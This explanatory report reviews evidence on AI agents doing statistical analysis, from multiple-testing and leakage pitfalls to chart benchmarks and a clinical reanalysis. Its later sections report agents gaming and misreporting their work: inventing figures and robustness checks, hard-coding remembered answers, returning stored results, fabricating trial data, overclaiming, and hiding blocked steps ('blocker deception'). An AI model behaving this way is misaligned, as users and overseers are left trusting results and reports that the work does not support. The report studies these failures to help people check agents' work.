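*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tested whether an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 could handle this kind of adjustment. The test used the LaLonde data, which come from an experiment on a 1970s American job-training program that raised participants' earnings by an estimated $1,794. Researchers often replace the experiment's control group with people from a national survey and check whether an adjusted comparison recovers the experimental result. Because the model could have memorized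 this well-known figure, the study disguised the data and shifted the true effect by known amounts. The agent's estimates moved about 80 cents for every dollar of shift, so it was not repeating the published figure.

When the agent wrote its own analysis code, it could not reliably keep its error smaller than the effect it was estimating. Telling it to use double machine learning, a method that adjusts for many covariates with predictive models, did not solve the problem. A workflow that guided the agent through the analysis had a median error of 19% with controls from one survey (the CPS) and 52% with controls from another (the PSID). For an effect of $1,794, those would be errors of about $340 and $930.

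The PSID comparison had poor overlap, meaning that few people in the survey resembled the trainees. When the researchers added a critic model, it certified the PSID result in only one repetition. Rejecting the result was right because no choice of covariates can make up for the lack of comparable people in the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 73.3% on StatABench's causal questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a similar model estimates a causal effect from real data.

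### Choices scored against experts

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' choices of variables and statistical models directly with those of experts, though the language models it tested are now two years old. Eleven experts independently analysed datasets from published research, including the one on football referees. They then judged which of each other's decisions, and of further ones suggested by GPT-4, were justified. The resulting answer key has 536 decisions across 12 datasets. These decisions cover which variables to include and in what role, how to calculate them from the columns, and which statistical model to fit. In the referee dataset, for example, an analyst might control for a player's physique and measure it by body mass index.

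The agents submitted a list of variables, code to transform the data and code to fit the model. GPT-4o matched the variables and models to the answer key by meaning, so "player physicality" and "how physically imposing the player is" counted as the same variable. For the transformations, the researchers compared the resulting columns and the steps that produced them, so an agent got credit for different code that gave the same values. Two of the researchers checked 615 of GPT-4o's outputs and found between 92% and 97% correct, depending on the type.

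Gu and colleagues calculated precision, the share of an agent's decisions that matched the answer key, and coverage, the share of the answer key that ten runs together matched. GPT-4o had the highest combined score, 44.8%, when working as an agent, compared with 41.7% when it wrote the analysis in one go. Scores were lowest for choosing a statistical model with the right variables, where every system had precision below 35% and coverage below 13%. The analyses were mostly basic, and many did not transform the data.

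Low coverage matters less than low precision to a user who wants one good analysis. Precision is also a harsh measure, because a sound choice that no expert listed counts as a miss. The better general-purpose models did well on BLADE's 188 multiple-choice questions, so they could often recognise a justified decision they would not have made themselves.

The harness can also make an analysis more basic. Zhu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 in two harnesses on 30 open-ended problems from modelling competitions. The harness with a rigid report template scored higher for structure (71.5 out of 100, against 34.0 for the more flexible harness) but lower for innovativeness (14.5 against 65.5).

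### Standard errors and clustering

The usual standard error assumes that every row is independent. Suppose that the clinic had followed 200 patients for five appointments each, giving 1,000 rows. Patients without reminders missed 30% of appointments and those with reminders missed 24%. If the agent treats the rows as independent, the standard error is 0.028 and p is about 0.03. But someone who misses one appointment is likely to miss others, so five rows from one patient carry less information than five rows from five patients. If the correlation between a patient's appointments is 0.3, the variance has to grow by the design effect,

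1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2.

The standard error then grows by a factor of √2.2 ≈ 1.48 to about 0.042, and p rises to about 0.15. The estimate stays at −6 percentage points, so checking the coefficient alone would not reveal this kind of error.

Adding one option to the code gives cluster-robust standard errors, which fix the problem but usually need several dozen clusters. A mixed model, which gives each patient their own baseline, can use the data more efficiently but makes more assumptions. Averaging each patient's appointments into a single row is the simplest solution, but it loses the detail about individual appointments.

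The main tests of statistical skill provide little evidence of how often agents handle clustered data correctly. StatABench does not include clustering among its 18 topics. BLADE compares the type of model and its variables, so two regressions that differ only in their standard errors would probably get the same score. It is therefore worth asking an agent what counts as one independent unit in the data and checking that the standard errors are based on that unit.

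### Assumption checks

After fitting a regression, an expert usually plots the residuals (the differences between observed and predicted values) to look for curves, outliers and uneven spread. Agents can more easily run a formal test, which returns a p-value, but such tests often miss serious problems in small samples and flag trivial ones in large samples. Models also seem to be weak at these tests, since checking distributions and comparing variances were Claude Sonnet 4.5's two lowest-scoring topics on StatABench.

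How an agent responds to a failed check matters more. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analyses, some of which contained a point where the evidence ruled out the planned next step. Experts who did not know which agent had done the work audited a sample of these decisions. They estimated that the final reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the analysis should have stopped (interval 31% to 61%). In 32 sampled cases where the agent had gone wrong in its code, 17 reports contained a conclusion or recommendation that the evidence ruled out. The other 15 left out the invalid figure or replaced it with something the experts accepted.

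*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found a similar pattern in 800 runs on research tasks by eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was labeled "Uncorrected-SelfAware", which apparently means that the agent noticed a problem but did not fix it. In 77.5% of runs, the conclusions did not fit the method. These were broad research projects, so the rates may be lower for a single regression. Even so, telling an agent what to do when a check fails is probably more useful than asking for more checks.

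### Multiple tests

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code randomly generated data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019) and drew a graph of the trend, although the association was due to chance.

Claude had run about 25 tests. On random data, each test has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 25 do so is

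0.95^25 ≈ 0.28,

so the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 72%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which gives 25 × 0.019 = 0.475. Claude made this correction only after Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust after so many comparisons. It then concluded that nothing in the dataset was significant.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, which makes sense when a single false claim would do serious harm, but with many tests it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, so it is better for screening many candidates before a follow-up study. In this case it also gave 0.475.

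Kucharski then started a new session with the same data, and Claude reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001) and offered explanations for the gap. Multiplying that p-value by 25 gives 0.0025, so the same correction would not have removed the finding. In the first session, Claude had called p = 0.019 its strongest result, so the two sessions must have made different comparisons or used different tests. A correction works only if the agent counts every test and each p-value is valid, and a user who sees only the final report can't easily check either condition.

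Agents from late 2026 still report findings from noise. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, and asked four frontier agents for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Each trial had nine outcomes measured at two times. If all 18 measurements were independent, testing each once would produce at least one significant result in about 60% of datasets. The agents could also choose subgroups and covariates, which may explain the higher rates. Asking for one compelling finding encouraged the agents to search for one, so a narrower question would probably have led to fewer false findings.

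Some agents corrected their p-values without a reminder, but this did not solve the problem, because they had chosen which tests to correct for after looking at the data. A simple case from the paper shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose that a study has six independent outcomes and no real effects, and that the analyst reports the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The chance of reporting p below 0.05 is

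0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^6) ≈ 0.22,

more than four times the nominal rate.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses an advantage agents have over people, which is that a researcher can reset them and run them again. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's original code on each one, to see whether the p-value is at least as small as the one reported. They then give subsamples of both kinds to fresh agents with the original prompt and count how often these choose the same analysis. The corrected p-value is

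corrected p = reported p × λ,

where λ is the chance that an agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is that small, divided by the chance that it chooses the analysis at all. If agents choose it on 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 30% overall, λ is 2, and a reported p of 0.03 becomes 0.06.

In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it explicitly tried to limit its search. The correction can take hundreds of extra runs, and it works poorly when a vague prompt leads the agent to a different analysis each time. It also does not account for a person rewriting the prompt after seeing the results.

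It takes less work to fix the analysis in advance, or to explore one part of the data and test the finding on the rest. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) found that four coding agents rarely did either, even when the data were easy to split. They also rarely checked whether their analysis would find a pattern in data that contained none. A user can check this by shuffling the outcome column and asking a fresh agent to analyse the file.

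### Train-test leakage

Some analyses aim to predict individual outcomes, such as which patients will miss their next appointment. The analyst fits a model on one part of the data, the training set, and measures its accuracy on the rest, the test set. Train-test leakage occurs when the analyst builds the model using information that would not be available at the time of prediction.

Suppose the clinic's file has a column showing whether staff phoned the patient after a missed appointment. In a test set of 100 appointments, patients missed 24, and staff phoned 22 of those patients. A model that predicts "missed" wherever there was a call is right 98 times out of 100. But staff have not yet phoned anyone about next week's appointments, so the model predicts that everyone will come. If patients again miss 24 of 100, its accuracy is 76% and it identifies none of the missed appointments. A model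 without that column might have had a lower test score but identified ten. Fitting gives the most weight to whatever predicts best in the training data, so a model with the leaked column learns little from age or past attendance.

Less obvious leaks come from how the analyst splits and reuses the data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes leaks that occur when records from the same patient end up in both the training and test sets, which lets the model recognise the patient, and when analysts adjust a model after each look at the test score. It recommends splitting by patient and locking the test set until the end. It also recommends choosing a model's settings with nested cross-validation, which uses only the training data for those choices. Steps such as scaling or encoding the columns also have to come after the split, because otherwise they use information from the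 test rows that a later split cannot remove.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured how much five kinds of leak inflated ROC-AUC on eight datasets. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The largest increase, 2.42 percentage points, came from including the test rows in target encoding, which replaces each category with its average outcome. Some preparation steps that ignored the outcome made almost no difference. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy as one sign of leakage, but an increase of two or three points would not look unusual, so someone has to read the code to find such a leak.

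*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) found test data leakage, misused metrics and results selected after the fact in tests of two open-source systems for automated research, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. *LeakBench* (2026) audits clinical prediction agents for variables that would not be available when the prediction is made. It relies on the agent's own declaration of where each variable came from, so it would miss a false declaration. It also does not cover leaks from preprocessing code.

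### Types of failure

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures on AgenticDataBench into ten types, seven for different skills and three for time limits and errors that the agent could not repair. Data analysis, which includes validation, summaries and statistical calculations, accounted for the largest share of failures, although the tasks called on other skills more often. Language models identified the failed skills, so the boundaries between types are approximate.

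Modelling failures were most common in credit risk tasks. The data were just two wide tables, but the agents had to derive complicated predictors from them. Scores on these tasks ranged only from 33.6% to 43.9% across twelve combinations of model and harness, which suggests that the difficulty was mostly in the modelling itself.

All the agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 were relatively strong in statistical modelling and uncertainty. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to use established statistical packages rather than write code from scratch. One of the four harnesses, DA-Agent, stopped any step after a minute, which sometimes interrupted the training of a model on a large table and forced the agent to use a simpler one. But when the researchers reran a sample of tasks that had hit time limits, longer limits did not significantly improve the scores, and some agents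 just spent longer in unproductive loops.

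## Drawing charts and reporting the findings

After an agent fits a model, it has to present the result, usually as a chart and some text. Most readers see only this part of the analysis, so a mistake here can mislead them even if the earlier work was sound. A well-written report can also hide earlier mistakes.

### Design choices in a chart

The first choice is the type of chart. Bars suit a comparison between groups, a line suits change over time, and a scatter plot suits the relation between two measurements. A line joining the 43 organisations in the New Brunswick data would make them look ordered when they aren't.

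The next choice is which quantity to plot. Suppose patients miss 40 of a clinic's 400 Monday appointments and 10 of its 50 Saturday ones. A chart of counts makes Monday look four times as bad, but the rate of missed appointments is 10% on Monday and 20% on Saturday. The clinic can use the counts to decide how many slots to overbook and the rates to decide which patients need reminders.

A bar chart can exaggerate a difference if its axis doesn't start at zero. In the reminder study, 30% of patients without a text missed their appointment, compared with 18% of those with one. If the axis starts at zero, the taller bar is 1.67 times the height of the shorter. If it starts at 15%, the visible bars are 15 and 3 points high, so the taller one is five times the height. In charts that use points or lines, the axis can start elsewhere because readers compare positions instead of lengths, although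 it still needs clear labels.

Uncertainty is harder to draw well. The standard errors of the two rates are

√(0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.046 and √(0.18 × 0.82/100) ≈ 0.038.

If the agent adds 95% confidence intervals to the bars, the intervals run from 21% to 39% and from 10.5% to 25.5%. They overlap, so many readers would conclude that there is no clear difference, although the test gave p = 0.045. If the agent instead draws one standard error on either side, the ranges are about 25% to 35% and 14% to 22%, which don't overlap. Both charts are correct, but readers can't tell which kind of range a chart shows unless it is labeled. A better chart would plot the difference itself, −12 percentage points, with its own interval of −23.7 to −0.3.

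### Checking that a chart is right

A program can easily check that a chart file exists, as Cui and Alexander did for their scatter plots, but this shows only that the plotting code ran. A person or a judge model can look at the image and assess whether it is readable and has the right form. Neither check would catch the duplicated patients in the clinic's joined table. If 6 of the 17 patients with two messages missed their appointment, the reminder group has 24 missed appointments in 117 rows, and its bar shows 20.5% instead of 18%. The chart would look fine, so someone has to compare the plotted values with the correct ones to find the error.

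Benchmarks differ in how many of these checks they make. *Text2Vis* (2025) scores whether the code runs and whether the accompanying text gives the right answer, each as pass or fail, and rates readability and chart correctness from 1 to 5. GPT-4o judges everything except whether the code runs, so the scores depend on how well that model reads a chart.

*VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton and colleagues, November 2026) compares the plotted values directly. It has 2,672 chart requests based on real charts, of which 843 come from programming assignments, 805 from scientific papers and 1,024 from the website Our World in Data. For the scientific charts, the researchers asked about 30,000 authors for the image, code and data. Experts then revised a model's draft requests into the wording they would use with a coding agent.

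The scoring program measures data similarity by recording the values that an agent's code passes to the plotting functions and comparing them with the values in the original chart. It gives a score from 0 to 1, so a chart with one misplaced point gets partial credit, whereas earlier tests often marked the whole chart wrong. A judge model separately compares images of the two charts for correctness.

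| Source of charts | Agent | Completed (%) | Right chart type (%) | Data similarity (0–1) | Correctness (0–100) | Readability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 100 | 92 | 0.68 | 74.7 | 4.91 |
| Assignments | Codex, GPT-5 | 100 | 90 | 0.61 | 69.9 | 4.85 |
| Assignments | Claude Code, Gemma 4 31B | 99 | 90 | 0.70 | 75.4 | 4.83 |
| Papers | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 100 | 93 | 0.81 | 77.0 | 4.83 |
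| Papers | Codex, GPT-5 | 100 | 93 | 0.80 | 72.4 | 4.72 |
| Papers | Claude Code, Gemma 4 31B | 99 | 94 | 0.78 | 70.8 | 4.72 |
| Our World in Data | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 100 | 97 | 0.69 | 78.8 | 4.76 |
| Our World in Data | Codex, GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 0.68 | 73.7 | 4.74 |
| Our World in Data | Claude Code, Gemma 4 31B | 99 | 95 | 0.62 | 72.3 | 4.85 |

These agents nearly always produced a chart, usually of the right type, and the judge rated the charts as easy to read, but the plotted values were much less accurate. Readability was a poor guide to accuracy. On the Our World in Data charts, Gemma had the highest readability score and the lowest data similarity of the three. Opus 4.7 got its highest correctness score on the same charts, although its data similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.81 on the scientific charts. Many of the Our World in Data charts are maps, which show values as shades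 of colour, so wrong values may have been harder for the judge to detect.

A chart can score below 1 without being wrong, because the benchmark compares it with a single original and a short request can leave room for another defensible choice of data. The reference values for Our World in Data are also imperfect. Codex with GPT-5 redrew each published chart from the site's data until a person judged the copy similar enough. The benchmark took its values from these copies, which could contain errors too small to see.

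Data preparation accounts for some of the real errors. On the scientific charts, Opus 4.7 scored 0.86 when the data were ready to plot and 0.73 when the agent first had to transform or simulate them. The harness also affected completion rates. With GPT-5, Codex completed all of the Our World in Data requests, while LIDA, an older charting system, completed 79%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may score higher.

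None of the benchmark's seven measures specifically covers uncertainty, so a chart with the right averages and no intervals could score well unless the original had intervals and the judge noticed they were missing. The measures do cover text spacing, and every system spaced text more tightly than recommended.

Other benchmarks test whether a model can write code that reproduces a chart from a picture of it. In *From Charts to Code* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro's code scored 93.59 for text elements, but its charts scored only 45.42 for visual fidelity, which was still the highest of any model. Models with better code tended to draw more faithful charts, so checking the code has some value. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) points out that these tests measure reconstruction, while tests that start from a written request measure whether the chart does what the user wanted. The low fidelity scores are therefore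 weak evidence of how often an agent will misreport a user's own data.

### How often reports mislead

A written report is harder to score than a chart because omissions can make it wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, an August 2026 study of 800 runs. It found that agents often detected problems without fixing them.

The researchers built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task described what was known before the paper and what the paper set out to resolve, but withheld the findings. Seventy were open-ended, and the other 30 had a measurable target, such as the best published score. Each of eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task once, taking 92 steps on average to plan the work, search the literature, run the analysis, write a report and review it.

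A judge agent then read each report together with the code, logs and data files, and looked for 45 types of failure. The researchers tested the judge on 50 runs that experts had also labelled. It was right about 85.4% of the failures it identified, and it found 80.7% of those the experts had identified (kappa 0.75). The table shows how often the judge found some of the failures that affect reporting.

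| Failure | Share of 800 analyses |
|---|---|
| Exaggerated findings and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Described a method that the code did not carry out | 72.1% |
| Omitted a critical limitation | 62.2% |
| Acknowledged contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusions | 60.8% |
| Made claims that could not be traced to the code or logs | 60.5% |

The average analysis had about 16 of the 45 types of failure, which suggests that the judge applied a strict standard. The judge's accuracy for individual types is unknown, so each percentage could be off by more than the overall figures suggest. The agents also had to run a whole research project, which leaves more room for these failures than running a single regression. The cases below show what can go wrong more clearly than the percentages do.

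### Numbers that no code produced

In one of these tasks, GPT-5-mini studied how much energy small neural networks use. Its report gave about 596 picojoules for a network after pruning, which removes half of the connections. The results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules for the same network, the same as before pruning. The agent had halved the figure in the text because it assumed the hardware would skip the missing connections. That assumption may be reasonable for some hardware, but the agent used it to support the claim that pruning saves energy, even though its own calculation had found no saving.

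An agent can also report a check that it never ran. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two historical texts on heredity and environment, and reported a robustness check based on 30 annotations from one text and 14 statements from the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the agent had scored itself. A separate model that graded the conclusions gave this run full marks on every dimension because it did not compare the report with the code. The invented check would probably make readers trust the main result more.

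### Results recalled instead of computed

An agent can also report a number that is correct but did not come from the data, as some did with the football referees. A similar case in the AutoResearch study involved the Lorenz-96 equations, a standard simplified model of the atmosphere. GLM-5.2 had to learn how the system behaves from noisy, incomplete observations. Instead, it wrote the standard equations into its script, with the usual value of 8 for their main constant. A second script estimated the constant as 8.004, but the final program replaced any estimate close to 8 with exactly 8. The program's predictions had an error of zero, which is impossible for a method that learns from noisy data. The judge ruled the run invalid.

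In another task, the agent had to learn the solutions of differential equations from examples. The documentation for one equation gave its exact solution, sin(πx), so the agent submitted that formula without reading the training data. It again got a near-perfect score without doing the analysis, but this time the answer came from a file instead of the model's memory.

Both agents predicted accurately because they recalled the right answer. A user's data may differ from the published version, for example by including newer records. A recalled result would then be wrong but look more credible because it agrees with the literature.

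### Missing data replaced by invented figures

When an agent can't find a number it needs, it may make one up and continue. MiniMax-M3 did this in a meta-analysis of published trials on body weight gain. For one source, its web tool replied that the averages and standard errors were in images it could not read, and that it could not invent them. The agent then wrote a script that "reconstructed" the averages for one trial from an assumed weight gain of about 2,800 grams in the control group. It reported that the highest dose had a significant negative effect (p = 0.047).

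Some of the other figures were real, and the agent labeled the step as a reconstruction in its code. But the p-value was calculated as if the invented averages were measurements. A more honest report would have left the trial out or shown how the result changed under different assumptions about the control group.

Some models invent results much more often than others. The judge found invented metrics, tables or charts in 3 of 100 analyses each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. The total number of failure types per analysis varied much less, from about 14 for Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen3.7-Max. Better models seem to invent fewer results, but their reports still need checking for unsupported claims and omissions.

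Invented figures also appear in business analysis. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built with the help of 502 current and former investment bankers. A typical task is to value a company in a spreadsheet and present the result in slides. Human bankers took five hours per task on average. A judge model scored each AI output against criteria written by bankers, about 150 per task. The strongest of the nine models in this April 2026 study, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the criteria. Bankers also rated a set of AI outputs and considered none ready to send without changes.

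Lau and colleagues sorted the failures in GPT-5.4's runs into four categories:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Faulty code or formulas | 41% |
| Faulty reasoning | 27% |
| Giving up on finding data | 18% |
| Grounding and fabrication | 13% |

The shares add up to 99%, so the 13% is probably a share of all failures, not of all tasks. In these cases, the agent filled gaps with invented figures and presented them as properly derived. Examples include offer prices typed into the spreadsheet, placeholder estimates of the savings from a merger, and effects on earnings per share with no calculation behind them. A banker would also use placeholders in a first draft, but would mark them for a colleague to replace.

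### Negative results and obstacles left out

The most common reporting failure in the AutoResearch study was overclaiming, which the judge found in 78.1% of analyses. In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tested whether a mathematical transformation of images improves an object detector. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers suggest that a usable detector needs well over 0.5. Neither detector worked, with the standard one scoring 0.015 and the modified one 0.150, but the report described the difference as a "9.8× improvement".

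The agent mentioned that both scores were low but argued that the comparison was still reliable. The 78.1% therefore includes reports where the agent played down a bad result as well as reports where it hid one. Both kinds would mislead a reader who sees only the summary, but a careful reader can correct the first kind using the report alone.

An agent may also recognise the problem and still leave its headline finding unchanged. In a task on forecasting heating and cooling demand, an agent reported that a simple model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. The neural network explained only 7.6% of the variation, when the agent expected over 60%, so the network had almost certainly failed to train. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its review, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Adding a basic forecast for comparison, such as repeating the previous value,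 would have taken one line of code.

Agents also leave practical obstacles out of their reports. In one BankerToolBench run, the agent sent more than ten identical requests for a company filing and each time received an error that the file was unavailable. It ignored the error message's suggestion to list the available filings, then declared the task complete despite the gaps in its data.

This problem persists in newer models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this kind of behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions,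 so people who use the models in another harness should probably include a similar instruction.

A missing file can be hard to notice in the results. If one of the 12 New Brunswick files had failed to open, the reappointment rate for the other 11 years would have looked ordinary. Unless the report mentioned the problem, a reader would assume the rate covered all 12 years.

### Tracing a report back to the analysis

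Most of these failures leave evidence in the agent's files. The simplest check is to trace every number in the report to a line of output. Suppose the clinic's report reads: "Reminders reduced missed appointments from 30% to 18%, a fall of 40% (p = 0.045), which would save about £9,000 a year." The two rates and the p-value should appear in the output. The 40% is 12 divided by 30, so anyone can recalculate it. But the clinic's files contain no costs, so the £9,000 must come from somewhere else. The same check on the energy study would have found 1,191.4 picojoules where the report had 596.

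The line has to come from a program that processed the data, because an agent can also type a number into a summary file. Spreadsheets have a similar problem. Lau and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 produced financial models that looked promising, but it had typed in most of the key values instead of calculating them with formulas. A colleague can't see where such a value came from, and the value doesn't change when someone corrects an assumption.

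Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the reported results. This works best in a new folder that contains only the code and the original data, so that the program can't read results left over from an earlier run. If the analysis involves random numbers, small differences are normal unless the code fixes the starting point of the random number generator.

However, a successful rerun does not prove that the result came from the data. In a task on correcting errors in quantum computers, one agent submitted a program that returned a stored answer by default. The program searched for the answer only if the user changed a setting, so ordinary reruns would have given the same result without the search.

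Changing the data is a good way to detect stored or recalled answers. In the clinic study, swapping the labels of the two groups and rerunning the code should change the estimated effect from −12 to +12 percentage points. If it stays at −12, the program is either not using the labels properly or not calculating the effect at all. The sin(πx) submission would have failed a similar test because its predictions did not depend on the training data.

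Invented inputs can pass all of these tests. The meta-analysis would give the same p-value on a rerun, and its result would change if the data changed. To find such inputs, a reviewer has to look for numbers typed directly into the code and ask for the source of each one. In the meta-analysis, comments in the script openly described the assumed control group.

The easiest way to find omissions is to list the errors, failed downloads, excluded files and fitted models in the log, and check which of them the report mentions. A reviewer can also use the log to identify false sources. One MiniMax-M3 report cited a Volkswagen web page as its primary source for the company's sustainability ratings, but the log showed that the agent had never opened that page. For Kucharski's random data, the log would have shown that about 25 tests were run, though only one finding was reported.

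## A clinical study analysed from start to finish

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out all these stages for a published clinical study. The agent reanalysed 12 years of data from an eye hospital, and they compared its plans, code, numbers and written conclusions with the original analysis.

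### The eye data and the published analysis

The patients had neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Doctors at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London treated them with injections of anti-VEGF drugs, which slow the growth of those vessels. The dataset covers 7,802 eyes, one per patient, and 118,255 visits between October 2008 and February 2020. Staff recorded vision as a letter score, based on how many letters the patient could read on a standard chart.

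Fu, Keenan and colleagues (2020), in *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years of Anti-Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor*, studied three outcomes in these data:

1. the time from the first injection until the eye scored at least 70 letters, which is good vision (about 20/40)
2. how long the eye then stayed at 70 letters or above
3. the time until the eye fell to 35 letters or below, which is poor vision (about 20/200)

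Some patients stopped attending before any of these events happened, and others had not yet had one when the data ended. Statisticians call such times censored, meaning the analyst knows only that the event had not happened by the last visit. Averaging only the eyes that reached 70 letters would leave out those that improved slowly and make treatment seem to work faster than it did.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate solves this by using each censored eye for as long as the clinic followed it. The estimate starts with all the eyes still waiting for the event. At each time when an event occurs, the analyst multiplies the share still waiting by

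1 − (eyes with the event at that time / eyes still under observation).

Suppose that five eyes start below 70 letters. One reaches 70 after a year, one patient stops attending after 18 months, and two more eyes reach 70 after two and three years. The last is still below 70 after four years. The estimated share still below 70 is 4/5 = 0.80 after one year. At two years, one of the three eyes still under observation reaches 70, so the share falls to 0.80 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53. At three years, one of the remaining two does, and it falls to 0.53 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27. The median is the time at which the share drops below half, here three years. In the real data, Fu and colleagues reported medians of 2.0 years to reach 70 letters, 1.1 years at that level and 8.7 years to fall to 35.

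They fitted a Cox model to find out which patients did better. The model describes the hazard, which is the rate at which eyes that have not yet had an event go on to have it. A hazard ratio is the factor by which this rate is multiplied when a predictor rises by a given amount. When the event was reaching 70 letters, the hazard ratio was 1.43 for every five letters of vision at the start of treatment, so an eye that started at 55 letters had a 43% higher rate of reaching 70 than one that started at 50.

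*Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model* (Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson, 2026) compares the model to a series of lotteries. Each time an eye reaches 70 letters, it wins a draw against all the eyes still waiting. An eye's characteristics determine how many tickets it holds. If an eye that started at 50 letters holds one ticket, an eye that started at 55 holds 1.43 and an eye that started at 60 holds 1.43² ≈ 2.04. If only these three are waiting, their chances of being the next to reach 70 letters are 22%, 32% and 46%. Fitting the model means finding the hazard ratios that best predict the actual winners.

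Concordance measures how well a fitted model ranks the eyes. It is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher hazard to the eye that reached the outcome first, counting only pairs where that order is known. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The original model for reaching 70 letters had a concordance of 0.749, based on 5,978 eligible eyes.

### Three prompts, three modes and 27 runs

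Wu and colleagues wrote three prompts that left different amounts of the work to the agent. In Prompt A, they supplied only the data and a description of the columns, and asked for two research questions. In Prompt B, they gave the three outcomes and asked the agent to write and then carry out its own statistical analysis plan, a document that fixes the sample, variables and models in advance. In Prompt C, they supplied a plan based on the original study's methods. The agent never received the original article or code.

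They tried each of the three prompts in three modes of Claude. Chat is an ordinary conversation in which the agent cannot run scripts by itself. Code writes and runs files on the user's computer. Cowork has the most freedom and can choose its own programming language and strategy. They ran each combination of prompt and mode three times between February and July 2026, for a total of 27 runs.

The nine runs on prompt A produced 18 questions. Two reviewers scored them out of 5, with averages of 4.2 for clinical importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. Six questions were about whether patients completed the initial course of injections on time, which the dataset already records as a yes-or-no column. More novel questions, such as why outcomes differ between ethnic groups, were hard to answer because the data contain little about income or access to care.

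The other 18 runs each had to complete an analysis, and 17 did. The table shows their results for reaching 70 letters. Five of the runs gave the hazard ratio per letter, which the table converts to a ratio per five letters.

| Run | Plan | Eyes | Hazard ratio for starting vision | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | – | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Chat 1 | Own | 5,794 | Crashed | 0.700 (after a rerun) |
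| Chat 2 and 3 | Own | 5,794 | 1.436 | 0.749 |
| Code 1, 2 and 3 | Own | 5,794 | 1.436 | 0.749 |
| Cowork 1 | Own | 5,978 | 1.427 | – |
| Cowork 2 | Own | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Cowork 3 | Own | 5,794 | 1.427 | – |
| Chat 1 | Supplied | 5,978 | 1.260 | – |
| Chat 2 | Supplied | 5,978 | 1.219 | – |
| Chat 3 | Supplied | 5,978 | about 1.430 | – |
| Code 1 | Supplied | 5,978 | 1.264 | – |
| Code 2 | Supplied | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 |
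| Code 3 | Supplied | 5,978 | about 1.430 | – |
| Cowork 1 | Supplied | 5,978 | 1.433 | – |
| Cowork 2 | Supplied | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |
| Cowork 3 | Supplied | Failed | – | – |

The Kaplan-Meier medians varied much less. In the completed runs, they were 2.03 to 2.04 years to reach 70 letters, 0.54 years at or above that level and 8.65 to 8.66 years to fall to 35. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that agents may be dependable at Kaplan-Meier estimation. But Fu and colleagues had published a median of 1.1 years at 70 letters or above, about twice what the agents found. The main text of the evaluation does not explain the difference. The analyses may have defined "sustained" differently, for example by allowing a brief dip below 70 in one but not the other.

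### The missing 184 eyes

All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan, and one of the Cowork runs, analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Wu and colleagues traced the error in the six Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality, such as ">" where the original code had "≥". The code runs with either operator, and both counts are plausible.

They do not say which variable the inequality applied to, but it may have been follow-up time. An eye with only one visit has a follow-up time of zero, so "time > 0" excludes it and "time ≥ 0" keeps it. Such an eye adds no information about how long improvement takes, which would explain why five of the six runs still matched the original hazard ratio and concordance almost exactly.

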